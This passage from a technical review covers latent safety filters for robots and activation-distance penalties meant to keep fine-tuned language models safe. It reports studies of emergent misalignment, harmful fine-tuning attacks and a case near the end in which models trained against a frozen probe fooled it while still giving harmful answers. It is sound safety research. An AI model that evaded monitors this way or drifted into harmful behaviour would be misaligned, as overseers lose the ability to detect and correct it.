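| Latents after a trained projector | 8.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% |
| True positions, no encoder | 5.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

(The paper gives the first column as a false positive rate. Its precision and recall figures fit together only if "positive" means safe, so these errors are missed dangers rather than false alarms.)

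With raw latents, the filter missed almost half of the unsafe states. Agrawal and colleagues corrected most of this with a projector, a small network that maps each latent to a new vector. They trained it on pairs of images labelled with the car's true positions. The target similarity was 1 when the car was in the same place in both images, and fell as the two positions moved apart. The raw latents must have contained the car's position, since the projector could recover it, but their cosine similarity didn't reliably show how close two positions were.

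The same was true of a real arm sweeping objects across a table. Raw similarity between embeddings from DINOv2, the pretrained image encoder, gave an ineffective value function, and the working version needed 300 recordings labelled with the objects' positions. So the user can choose a new picture at any time, but only of the kind of failure the labels describe. There is no reason to expect a projector trained on positions to give a useful distance to a picture of a cracked plate.

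Although the projected space has better distances, only 50.4 per cent of runs stayed safe when the researchers ran the whole filter in it. They attribute the drop to information that the projection had discarded. Its training target depended only on position, so nothing in its training required it to keep the car's heading. A car driving towards the forbidden spot and one driving away from it can therefore have the same embedding, although they need different steering.

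The lost heading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another version, the car's own latent stayed intact and only the forbidden picture went through the projector. The share of safe runs still fell to 82.8 per cent, although the heading in that picture is irrelevant. Even so, the filter seems to need the full latent for predicting and steering, and the projected latent only for measuring similarity to the failure.

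### What conformal calibration guarantees

The designer still has to choose the threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that sets it from examples and limits how often the filter misses a failure. Suppose the filter gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses any that score at least τ. The designer scores n actions known to be unsafe and chooses an acceptable miss rate α. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

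If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the action only if its score takes one of the lowest k places, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), at most α. With 598 examples and α = 0.02, k is 11 and the probability is 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

The argument holds for any encoder and any quality of scores, provided that the designer fixes the scoring rule before looking at the examples and that the examples and the new action are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It limits only the average miss rate over all unsafe actions, so the rate for some kinds of danger can be much higher.

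AnySafe sets its threshold δ in this way. When the researchers counted two images as the same failure if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden spot averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively. Calibration can therefore set the size of the region quite well once the projector has made distances meaningful. But the guarantee covers only the similarity measure, and the filter acts on V, which a network approximates. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the approximation errors are small.

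The filter itself can also break exchangeability. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, note that a filter makes the robot perform recovery actions, which may be missing from the calibration recordings.

Calibration cannot make up for a poor representation. If the danger score were a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the scene, calibration with α = 0.02 would put τ near 0.02. The filter would then accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions, as guaranteed, but it would also accept about 2 per cent of safe actions, and the robot would hardly move. The guarantee limits missed failures but not unnecessary refusals, which depend on how well the scores separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

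### States with the same latent

The set of all states that an encoder maps to one latent is called a fiber. Scores computed from latents are the same for every state in a fiber, so a filter that receives only latents has to treat those states alike.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a latent space can omit the information needed to mark out an unsafe region. Its example is a cart that balances a pole while rolling along a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so a world model can predict these latents perfectly. In two simulated runs, the latents and actions were identical at every moment, but one cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor that receives only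 latents and actions could have told the runs apart.

This limits the common safeguard of watching for errors in the world model. Cao and Bansal measure the Euclidean distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder then produces. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V inside the ball. In one test, a simulated car reached a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The errors rose, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

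The other filters tested failed to prevent a crash. One was the method from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which treats a latent as a failure if several networks make different predictions about it. On the slippery patch, the networks all made the same wrong prediction, so the method did not detect the danger.

Cao and Bansal's method worked because slipping changed the latents in a way the world model did not predict. The position of the cart under the pole does not affect the latents, so the prediction error would stay at zero and the ball would not grow. The ball also has the problems of Euclidean distance in an uneven space, since it extends equally far in every direction, whether or not that direction matters for safety. Its statistical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not directly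 limit how often the robot fails.

To measure the damage from lost information, Mootz and colleagues define the fiber defect,

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)],

where h is the true safety of a state, x_z is a reference state in the fiber of z, and x ranges over the states in the fiber that the system can reach. The defect is the furthest that safety can fall below the reference without any change in the latent. A designer can allow for it by keeping an extra margin of that size, plus another for errors in the world model. If the hidden part of the state settles down by itself, the defect is finite. If it can grow without limit and keeps making the system less safe, no margin is enough.

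They estimated the defect for small encoders trained on the cart and pole, where safety fell from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at either end. Half of the encoders had an additional training loss that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. This loss cut the median defect from 0.803 to 0.032. The improvement did not show up in the world model's error, which was higher on average with the additional loss (1.29 compared with 0.96). These encoders received the true state as input, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the same fix would work with images.

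### Counting the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot's recordings usually lack. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a measure that needs only recorded transitions, each with an observation, an action and a label for whether the outcome was safe. Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent, so the measure groups similar latents and actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe transition.

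The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in cells containing at least one unsafe transition. It is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it treats everything in a cell alike and lets no unsafe transition through. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe transition, including all the safe transitions in it. If it refuses only those cells, the share of safe transitions it refuses is exactly the overlap.

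| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 4 | Refuse |
| D | 10 | 5 | Refuse |

In this example, the overlap is (30 + 20 + 10)/100 = 60 per cent. Half of it comes from cell B, where a single unsafe transition falls in with 30 safe ones. Accepting B would reduce the refusals to 30 per cent, but the filter would miss one unsafe transition in ten. A better encoder might put that transition in a different cell from the safe ones.

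The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100 per cent if one cell contains everything and zero if every transition has its own cell, so it is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution. It is not a strict limit for the filters that engineers deploy, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian compared three ways of building a filter for a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. Each episode places a block at a random location. Only the camera can detect the block, while other sensors also measure the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

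The planner uses the same world model in every case, but the filter takes its latent from that model, from a copy trained jointly to predict the safety labels, or from a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to miss at most 2 per cent of hazards.

| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
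|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained jointly on labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters come within sampling error of the 2 per cent target, but they are not equally safe around the block. The filter that uses the planner's latent accepts 15.3 per cent of the hazards that exist only because of the block. It still meets the overall target because it rejects nearly all the other hazards, which involve the walls.

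The next test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent classified both scenes the same way in every pair. With the separate encoder, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of pairs.

In the planner's latent space, the median distance between the two scenes in each of these pairs was about 0.00001 times the median distance between scenes from different pairs. The ratio was 0.01 in the jointly trained space and 0.88 in the separate encoder's. Standardising each coordinate beforehand hadn't solved the problem. If moving the block were a side effect, a distance penalty computed on the planner's latents would barely increase.

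Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder's filter reduced the collision rate to 7 per cent. The other two filters allowed fewer collisions, largely because they stopped the ball in more than 60 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal.

The comparison comes from one maze and one world model. The jointly trained version was trained only once, with one weight on the safety labels, so a larger weight might have helped. A classifier given the full true state, including the position of the block, refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16.1 per cent for the separate encoder. Part of that encoder's advantage therefore seems to come from arranging the information in a way a small classifier can use.

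### What the camera cannot see

A separate encoder can recover information that the first encoder dropped from an image, but not information the image never contained. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested filters on heat, which an infrared camera measures but an ordinary camera mostly does not.

In a simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and has to leave before it overheats. The ordinary camera shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the plate. A filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where it burned but the camera showed no marks. When infrared images were included in both the filter's training and its input, the vehicle left in time.

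The results were similar for a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. With an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, and with infrared as well it did so every time. Without infrared, the filter often stepped in early enough, but its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so the fallback policy left the pan where it was.

A designer can check for this problem before training a filter by estimating how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. In the simulation, an ordinary image removed about 18 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle had overheated, and an infrared image removed about 91 per cent. The gap looked much smaller in classification accuracy, at 86 and 98 per cent, partly because the correct label was usually "safe".

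Infrared images can also help even when they are available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that took ordinary images as input but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in every trial, presumably because the model had learned how the pan heats up over the plate and cools after being lifted. The filter's timing was still poor, and it often intervened earlier than necessary, because it could not observe the temperature.

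In a later experiment, a robot was about to tip an opaque bottle that might contain rice. One filter used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor, which can help detect whether the bottle is full. The researchers calibrated both to miss at most 12 per cent of spills. Both let the robot tip a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials. When the bottle was empty, and so safe to tip, the filter with the touch sensor allowed the action in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 per cent.

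## Does keeping a language model's activations close keep its behaviour safe?

Anyone who fine-tunes a language model usually has an example of the behaviour to keep in the original model, which refuses dangerous requests and mostly gives sensible advice. A designer can freeze a copy of the original, run both models on the same text, and penalise the squared L2 distance between their activations, the internal vectors that each layer produces for each token (a word or part of a word). The designer hopes that similar activations will lead to similar behaviour. Unlike a safety filter, this approach doesn't need a description of what to avoid.

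### A penalty from computer vision

The best-known penalty of this kind is LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". It comes from Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, who wanted image networks to learn a new task without losing their ability to recognise other things. LDIFS adds a distance penalty to the usual training loss:

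L = L_task + λ·(1/N)·Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Here x₁, …, x_N are the training images. Φ(x) joins the activations from five depths of the network into one vector, and Φ₀(x) is the corresponding vector from the frozen copy.

One test of the LDIFS penalty used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. After ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy on eight other tasks fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points. With LDIFS it fell by 0.7 points, and accuracy on the house numbers was almost the same (97.0 per cent, compared with 97.3 after ordinary fine-tuning). When the new task was satellite images, accuracy on the other tasks fell by an average of 5.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning but rose by 0.9 with LDIFS. The penalty used only images from the new task, but the activations for other kinds of image also stayed close to the originals.

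Mukhoti and colleagues measured accuracy on the other tasks by training a new linear classifier on the network's embeddings each time. This tests whether the embeddings still contain the information needed to tell the images apart. Safety also depends on how a model uses its information, since a language model could still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

### Emergent misalignment

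Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leads to harmful behaviour across many. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LDIFS and several other methods prevent it.

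They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked it open-ended questions on other subjects, and a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Their version of LDIFS compares activations at every fifth layer and at every token. They also tested a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical. If the original gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.04 when the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and about 1.76 when it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence depends only on the output probabilities, so a change of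 coordinates inside the network doesn't affect it if the outputs stay the same.

A penalty should also let the model learn harmless tasks. One test of this, operator swap, uses arithmetic problems in which the symbols have new meanings. For example, "+" means multiply and "×" means add.

| Measure | No penalty | LDIFS | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after code data | 4.01% | 3.64% | 0.38% |
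| Misaligned answers after legal data | 25.29% | 26.75% | 2.21% |
| Misaligned answers after medical data | 19.75% | 20.21% | 1.58% |
| Misaligned answers after security data | 26.25% | 24.42% | 2.04% |
| Correct answers, "+" and "×" swapped | 30.00% | 29.40% | 0.00% |

LDIFS made almost no difference to any of these scores. The KL penalty cut misaligned answers by about nine-tenths, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped operators and two other rearrangements of the symbols. It did not stop the model from learning every unfamiliar task. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6 per cent with the KL penalty and 41.6 per cent without it.

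Each score comes from a single run. The paper lists the KL result for legal data twice, as 2.21 and 2.96 per cent for the same penalty weight, which roughly indicates how much scores can vary. The small differences between LDIFS and no penalty could therefore easily be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the KL penalty's large effect on all four datasets.

### A weak penalty or an unsuitable metric?

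LDIFS may have failed because the penalty was too weak to affect training, or because squared distance between activations is the wrong thing to limit. Kaczér and colleagues varied the weight λ over a factor of 100, which helps separate these explanations. The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers on other subjects, and "Narrow" is the percentage of misaligned answers on new questions from the training subject. They wanted "Narrow" to stay high, despite the harmful content, as a sign that the model could still learn what its training data taught.

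| Weight λ | LDIFS, broad | LDIFS, narrow | KL, broad | KL, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 19.5 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 19.1 | 36.0 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

With LDIFS, neither column changes consistently. If the penalty had held the activations tightly in place, it would probably have interfered with some of the learning, wanted or unwanted. A weak penalty is therefore the simpler explanation. It would also explain the operator-swap result, since a model that LDIFS hardly constrained would be free to learn the new arithmetic.

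Mukhoti and colleagues tried weights up to 100 and used 10, so a larger weight might have worked here too. But they scaled each layer's activations to length 1 before measuring the distance, and the language-model formula does not include that step, so the two weights may not be comparable.

The ablation does not rule out a problem with the metric, though. The penalty could have greatly reduced the distance if the model could learn the same behaviour with a smaller change in its activations. Measuring how far the activations moved at each penalty weight would settle the question. If they moved just as far at λ = 1 as with no penalty, the penalty was too weak. Even without that measurement, there is reason to doubt the metric, because a few high-variance coordinates can dominate a squared distance while thousands of others dilute whatever is relevant to safety.

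The KL columns show a trade-off between reducing broad misalignment and preserving narrow learning. At a weight of 0.03, the penalty reduces broad misalignment by 43 per cent and narrow learning by only 4 per cent, so it doesn't slow all learning equally. At a weight of 0.1, it reduces narrow learning by nearly half.

A method that uses no distance did better on these two measures. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in harmless conversations equal to 5 per cent of the training data. They chose conversations that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. Broad misalignment averaged 1.0 per cent over the four datasets and narrow misalignment 36.3 per cent, and the model still learned the swapped operators.

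### The same drift with different behaviour

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the metric. The paper measures drift, the L2 distance between a model's internal vectors and those of the original safe model, and a harmful score, the percentage of responses that a moderation model classified as harmful. In a stress test, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while drift stayed near 35. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data produced more drift than this. The distance between the models' weights was no better a guide, falling from 0.90 to 0.88 in another test while the harmful score rose from 8 to 73.

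Activation drift of the same size can switch a model's likely first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" or leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose that at the start of a reply the model's score for "Sorry" is 4 higher than its score for "Sure", which makes "Sorry" e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. Suppose also that moving the final activation by one unit in the most sensitive direction changes this gap by 1. Moving it 8 units toward "Sure" then makes "Sure" 55 times as likely as "Sorry". A total drift of 35 units could combine this move with 34.1 units in perpendicular directions, or it could be entirely perpendicular and leave the gap unchanged.

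In this example, a penalty that kept total drift below 4 could still work, because "Sorry" would always stay more likely than "Sure". But it would also prevent nearly all of the harmless movement that a new task may require. In the stress test, the harmful change needed less drift than ordinary learning, so no single limit on total drift would have blocked the harmful change while allowing ordinary learning.

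Another weakness is that activations are only half of what determines a layer's output. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, consider a layer that multiplies its input activations h by weights W and applies a function f. For small changes, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀·Δh + ΔW·h₀),

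where W₀ and h₀ are the original values, Δh and ΔW are the changes, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If a penalty holds Δh at zero, the term ΔW·h₀ remains. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 give 6, but if training changes the weight to −3, the same activation gives −6.

This argument shows only that behaviour can change. It is weaker against a penalty on several layers, because a change in one layer's output alters the activations at the next penalised layer. But the penalty doesn't constrain the layers after the last penalised one. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a penalty on every fifth layer probably leaves the last two or three unconstrained.

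### Anchoring the final activation

The remedy in *Safety Anchor* is to penalise changes to the final hidden state, the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt. No later layer follows, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on this vector and the unembeddings, which stay fixed during training. If the vector is unchanged, the probabilities for the first token of the reply are unchanged as well.

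Before fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues record the original model's final hidden state h₀(x′) for each of K harmful requests x′, which they call safety anchors. They then train with

L = L_task + λ·(1/K)·Σ ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖².

The distance here covers only requests that the model should refuse, so the activations for all other text can move as far as the task requires. LDIFS instead measures distance on whatever data the model is learning from.

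The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, using data that also contained some harmful examples. These are averages over the four tasks, with eight anchors and λ = 50:

| Defence | What it tries to limit | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Drift of internal vectors | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Lisa | Distance between weights | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Changes in output probabilities | 25.1 | 76.0 |
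| Safety anchors | Drift of final hidden states on harmful requests | 5.7 | 78.2 |

The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer it was applied to. On one task, the harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 of 32 and 55.9 at layer 30, and it fell to 5.8 only at layer 32. Leaving the last two layers unpenalised was therefore enough to restore most of the harmful behaviour. This fits the argument of Peng and colleagues and suggests that the unpenalised layers in the LDIFS experiment could have mattered too.

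Mukhoti and colleagues had found the opposite for image networks, where penalising only the last layer worked much less well than penalising layers at several depths. The two results are compatible because the aims differ. Earlier layers may have to be preserved to keep everything a network can recognise, but preserving one response to one kind of request requires only the right output.

The penalty weight λ also had a visible effect, unlike in the LDIFS experiment. On the same task, the harmful score fell from 67.8 with no penalty to 5.8 at λ = 50 and 4.1 at λ = 200, but at λ = 200 the task score had also dropped by 1.7 points. Weights between 10 and 100 worked about equally well, so the designer does not have to choose the weight precisely.

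A single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues attribute this to clustering, since holding one point in place may also hold its neighbours. In the final layer, the average squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5 for other harmful requests and about 6.8 for harmless ones, so distance seems to separate the two groups, at least in that layer. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how to store bleach, would be a harder test because they may also lie close to the anchor.

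The anchors, the harmful training examples and the test requests were separate parts of the same collection, and the moderation model that scored the responses was built for that collection, so the results may be worse for other kinds of request. The penalty directly constrains only the start of the reply, and presumably works because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. It cannot make an unsafe model safe, and Lu and colleagues note that it does not stop prompts designed to trick a model that has not been retrained.

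### Penalising movement along one direction

A designer can choose which part of the movement to penalise instead of choosing the prompts. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation by (3, 4, 12), and only the first coordinate is related to refusing. The squared L2 distance is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, mostly from the third coordinate. A penalty on the first coordinate alone is 9, and training can reduce it to zero without changing the other two.

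Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, apply this to a puzzling case in which training on harmless mathematics, code and other reasoning made models more likely to fulfil harmful requests. To find a safety direction, they gave the original model 520 harmful requests, each followed once by a standard refusal and once by a compliant reply. At each layer ℓ, the direction S_ℓ is the average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length 1. The displacement along it and the training loss are

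d_ℓ = (h_ℓ − h₀,ℓ)·S_ℓ and L = L_task + γ·(1/|M|)·Σ d_ℓ²,

where h_ℓ and h₀,ℓ are the activations of the new and original models, M is the set of penalised layers and γ is the weight, which they set to 0.5.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
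| Qwen2.5-3B, graduate science questions | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate science questions | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty returned both models to about their original level of safety. It may have weakened scientific reasoning somewhat, although the test had 448 questions, so part of the decline could be due to chance. Scores on competition mathematics varied too much to show a clear loss.

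Zhu and colleagues first penalised layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model. The displacement in those layers fell to almost zero, but safety did not recover, and the later layers were still displaced as much as without the penalty. Safety recovered only when they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, and penalising too many layers made safety worse. A small distance at the penalised layers is therefore poor evidence that the whole model has stayed safe.

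The researchers used the same 300 harmful requests to choose the layers and to measure the result, which may make the method look more effective than it is. Scores on a separate multiple-choice test of safety knowledge also recovered, from 57.9 to 69.6 per cent in the smaller model and from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent in the larger.

They also trained linear probes on the activations. After ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Fine-tuning had preserved the information about harm but not the behaviour that depended on it, a difference the image experiments could not reveal.

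Displacement along the refusal direction leaves much of the lost safety unexplained. Across requests, its rank correlation with the increase in harmfulness was 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B model. The method assumes that one direction per layer, measured at the last token, is enough to represent refusal. Because the refusals followed a fixed template, the direction may partly reflect that template's wording. Squaring the displacement also penalises a shift towards refusal as much as a shift away from it.

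The evidence covers only two models from one family. Under similar training, Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and a larger Qwen model did not show the pattern of lower safety with intact reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues could not test the remedy on them.

### Penalising movement within a subspace

If refusal depends on several directions, a penalty along one of them leaves the others free. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, therefore estimate a refusal subspace, the span of a few perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_k. They put these into the columns of a matrix B and penalise

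‖BBᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²,

where h is the original activation and h̃ the edited one. Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps the part of the change that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. If the first two coordinates in the earlier example both matter for refusal, the penalty for moving by (3, 4, 12) is 9 + 16 = 25.

The test used a small set of harmful training examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and on school mathematics problems. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method, used here without any protection. RepBend is an earlier defence that pushes apart the activations for safe and unsafe text.

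| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals | Rated at or near maximum harm | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 29.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 88.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 99.2% | 21% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its activations, so it differs from LoRA in more than the penalty. However, Asif and Amiri also tried such modules without the penalty, and safety deteriorated quickly, which suggests that the penalty itself is important. RefusalGuard scored 9 percentage points lower than LoRA in mathematics.

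The safety measures in the table are inconsistent. If 99 per cent of responses were refusals and 21 per cent were at or near the maximum for harm, about a fifth of all responses must have counted as both. The attack rate of 0.9 per cent probably makes RefusalGuard look safer than it is, although it did better than the alternatives on every safety measure.

The method assumes that the refusal subspace is low-dimensional and that an estimate of it from the original model stays valid. Asif and Amiri compute this estimate once and hold it fixed, but they also found that the subspace rotates during unprotected fine-tuning, so the estimate can become outdated.

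Peng and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to protect. This is a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They train it largely on harmful prompts that the original model refuses, and penalise squared changes in the safety-related features on such prompts. Because of their argument about ΔW, they also restrict the weight updates to directions that barely affect the model's outputs on harmful prompts. The method assumes that the features the autoencoder finds on refused prompts produce the refusal, rather than just tend to accompany it.

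### Harm that refusal does not cover

Safety anchors, the safety direction and the refusal subspace are all methods for preserving refusals, but emergent misalignment mostly appears in answers to ordinary questions, where refusing would not help. If someone asks what to do about boredom and the model recommends something dangerous, a penalty on changes to refusal may be close to zero. Evidence that these methods preserve refusals is therefore only weak evidence that they would have prevented emergent misalignment, which LDIFS failed to prevent.

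A direction for a more general trait might cover such cases. Kaczér and colleagues computed an "evil" direction from the difference between a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil and when it was instructed to be helpful. They added this vector to the activations during training, rather than penalising movement along it, and removed it afterwards, so that fitting the harmful data required less change to the model's weights in that direction. Averaged over the four datasets, broad misalignment fell from 18.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model still learned the swapped operators.

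Performance on the narrow task dropped more, with misaligned answers on the training subject falling from 35.7 to 22.8 per cent. The method also failed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on mathematics. This training normally raised accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, but with a vector of the same strength as in the other experiments, accuracy fell to 38 per cent.

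## What happens when the encoder changes while the penalty is in force?

If an encoder keeps learning while a designer uses it to measure distance, it gives the same photograph of a room a different vector from one week to the next. This is called representation drift, and it can raise the penalty when nothing in the room has moved. In the fine-tuning experiments above, "drift" meant the movement of a model's activations away from those of the original model, which the penalty was meant to limit.

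Asif and Amiri point out that fine-tuning may weaken refusals either because the activations for harmful prompts leave the region linked to refusal or because the region itself changes. A distance measured from the original region can't distinguish these two causes. LDIFS has a similar problem, since it penalises a rotation of the activations even if later layers undo it and the model behaves exactly as before.

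### Rotation and scaling

Suppose the designer encodes the untouched room once and stores the result, b = (1, 0). Further training then rotates the space by 10 degrees. The untouched room now has the embedding (0.98, 0.17), which is 2·sin 5° ≈ 0.17 away from the stored vector, so the robot is penalized for a change that never happened. It could avoid the penalty by rearranging the room, because an arrangement whose embedding used to be at −10 degrees now has the embedding (1, 0).

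The designer can instead store the photograph and encode it again with the current encoder. Rotating both points or shifting them by the same amount leaves the distance between them unchanged, but stretching changes it. In the table, moving a chair changes the embedding by 0.50 under the original encoder and leaves the embedding's length at 1.

| Change in the encoder | Untouched room, stored vector | Chair moved, stored vector | Chair moved, both re-encoded |
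|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 0.17 | 0.33 or 0.67, depending on direction | 0.50 |
| All embeddings twice as long | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| All embeddings a tenth as long | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

If both points are re-encoded, the untouched room is always at distance zero, but doubling the encoder's scale has the same effect as doubling λ. If λ is 1 and moving the chair gains the robot 0.7 in task reward, the robot moves the chair when the distance is 0.5 but leaves it alone when the scale doubles and the distance becomes 1. With a squared L2 penalty, doubling the scale multiplies the penalty by four. Cosine distance does not change under a uniform change of scale, but an uneven stretch can change it.

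### When the penalty trains the encoder

The penalty itself can also make the encoder shrink distances. Suppose a training loss contains λ‖φ(s) − φ(b)‖² and gradient descent can adjust the encoder's weights. Training can then lower this term by changing the robot's behaviour to keep s close to b, or by changing the encoder to give s and b more similar vectors. If the encoder divides every embedding by 100 and the next layer multiplies by 100, the term falls by a factor of 10,000 and the robot behaves as before. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector.

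A stop-gradient prevents training from lowering the penalty by changing the encoder. The training software still calculates the distance, but it treats the encoder's weights as constants when it computes how to lower the penalty, so only the robot's behaviour can change to lower it. The designer has to block the gradient through both embeddings, because a gradient through just one can still train the encoder to produce the same output for every input, which makes the distance zero. A penalty subtracted from a reward usually doesn't need a stop-gradient, since most reinforcement learning algorithms treat the reward as a plain number. In either case, the encoder's other training losses can still change the embeddings.

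*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured a collapse of this kind in small language models trained on made-up stories. One network described an activation in words, and another tried to rebuild the activation from the description. Dingeto then trained the language model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. The model predicted text as well as before, but facts such as a character's location became harder to recover from the model's activations. Newly trained probes were less accurate too, so the training had removed information rather than just moving it.

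In fine-tuning, the designer can't block the gradient entirely, because the penalty works by changing the network that produces the activations. LDIFS avoids collapse by taking its reference vectors from a frozen copy of the network, so shrinking all the activations would increase the distance. But a fixed reference can leave other loopholes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes one in a related penalty based on which side of a plane an activation lies on. A linear probe gives each activation h the score w·h + b, which is proportional to its signed distance from the plane, and a positive score indicates harmful text. The researchers penalised high scores in two models that readily answered harmful requests.

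With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones to the harmless side of the frozen probe's boundary. A new linear probe could still separate the two kinds of text about as well as before training.

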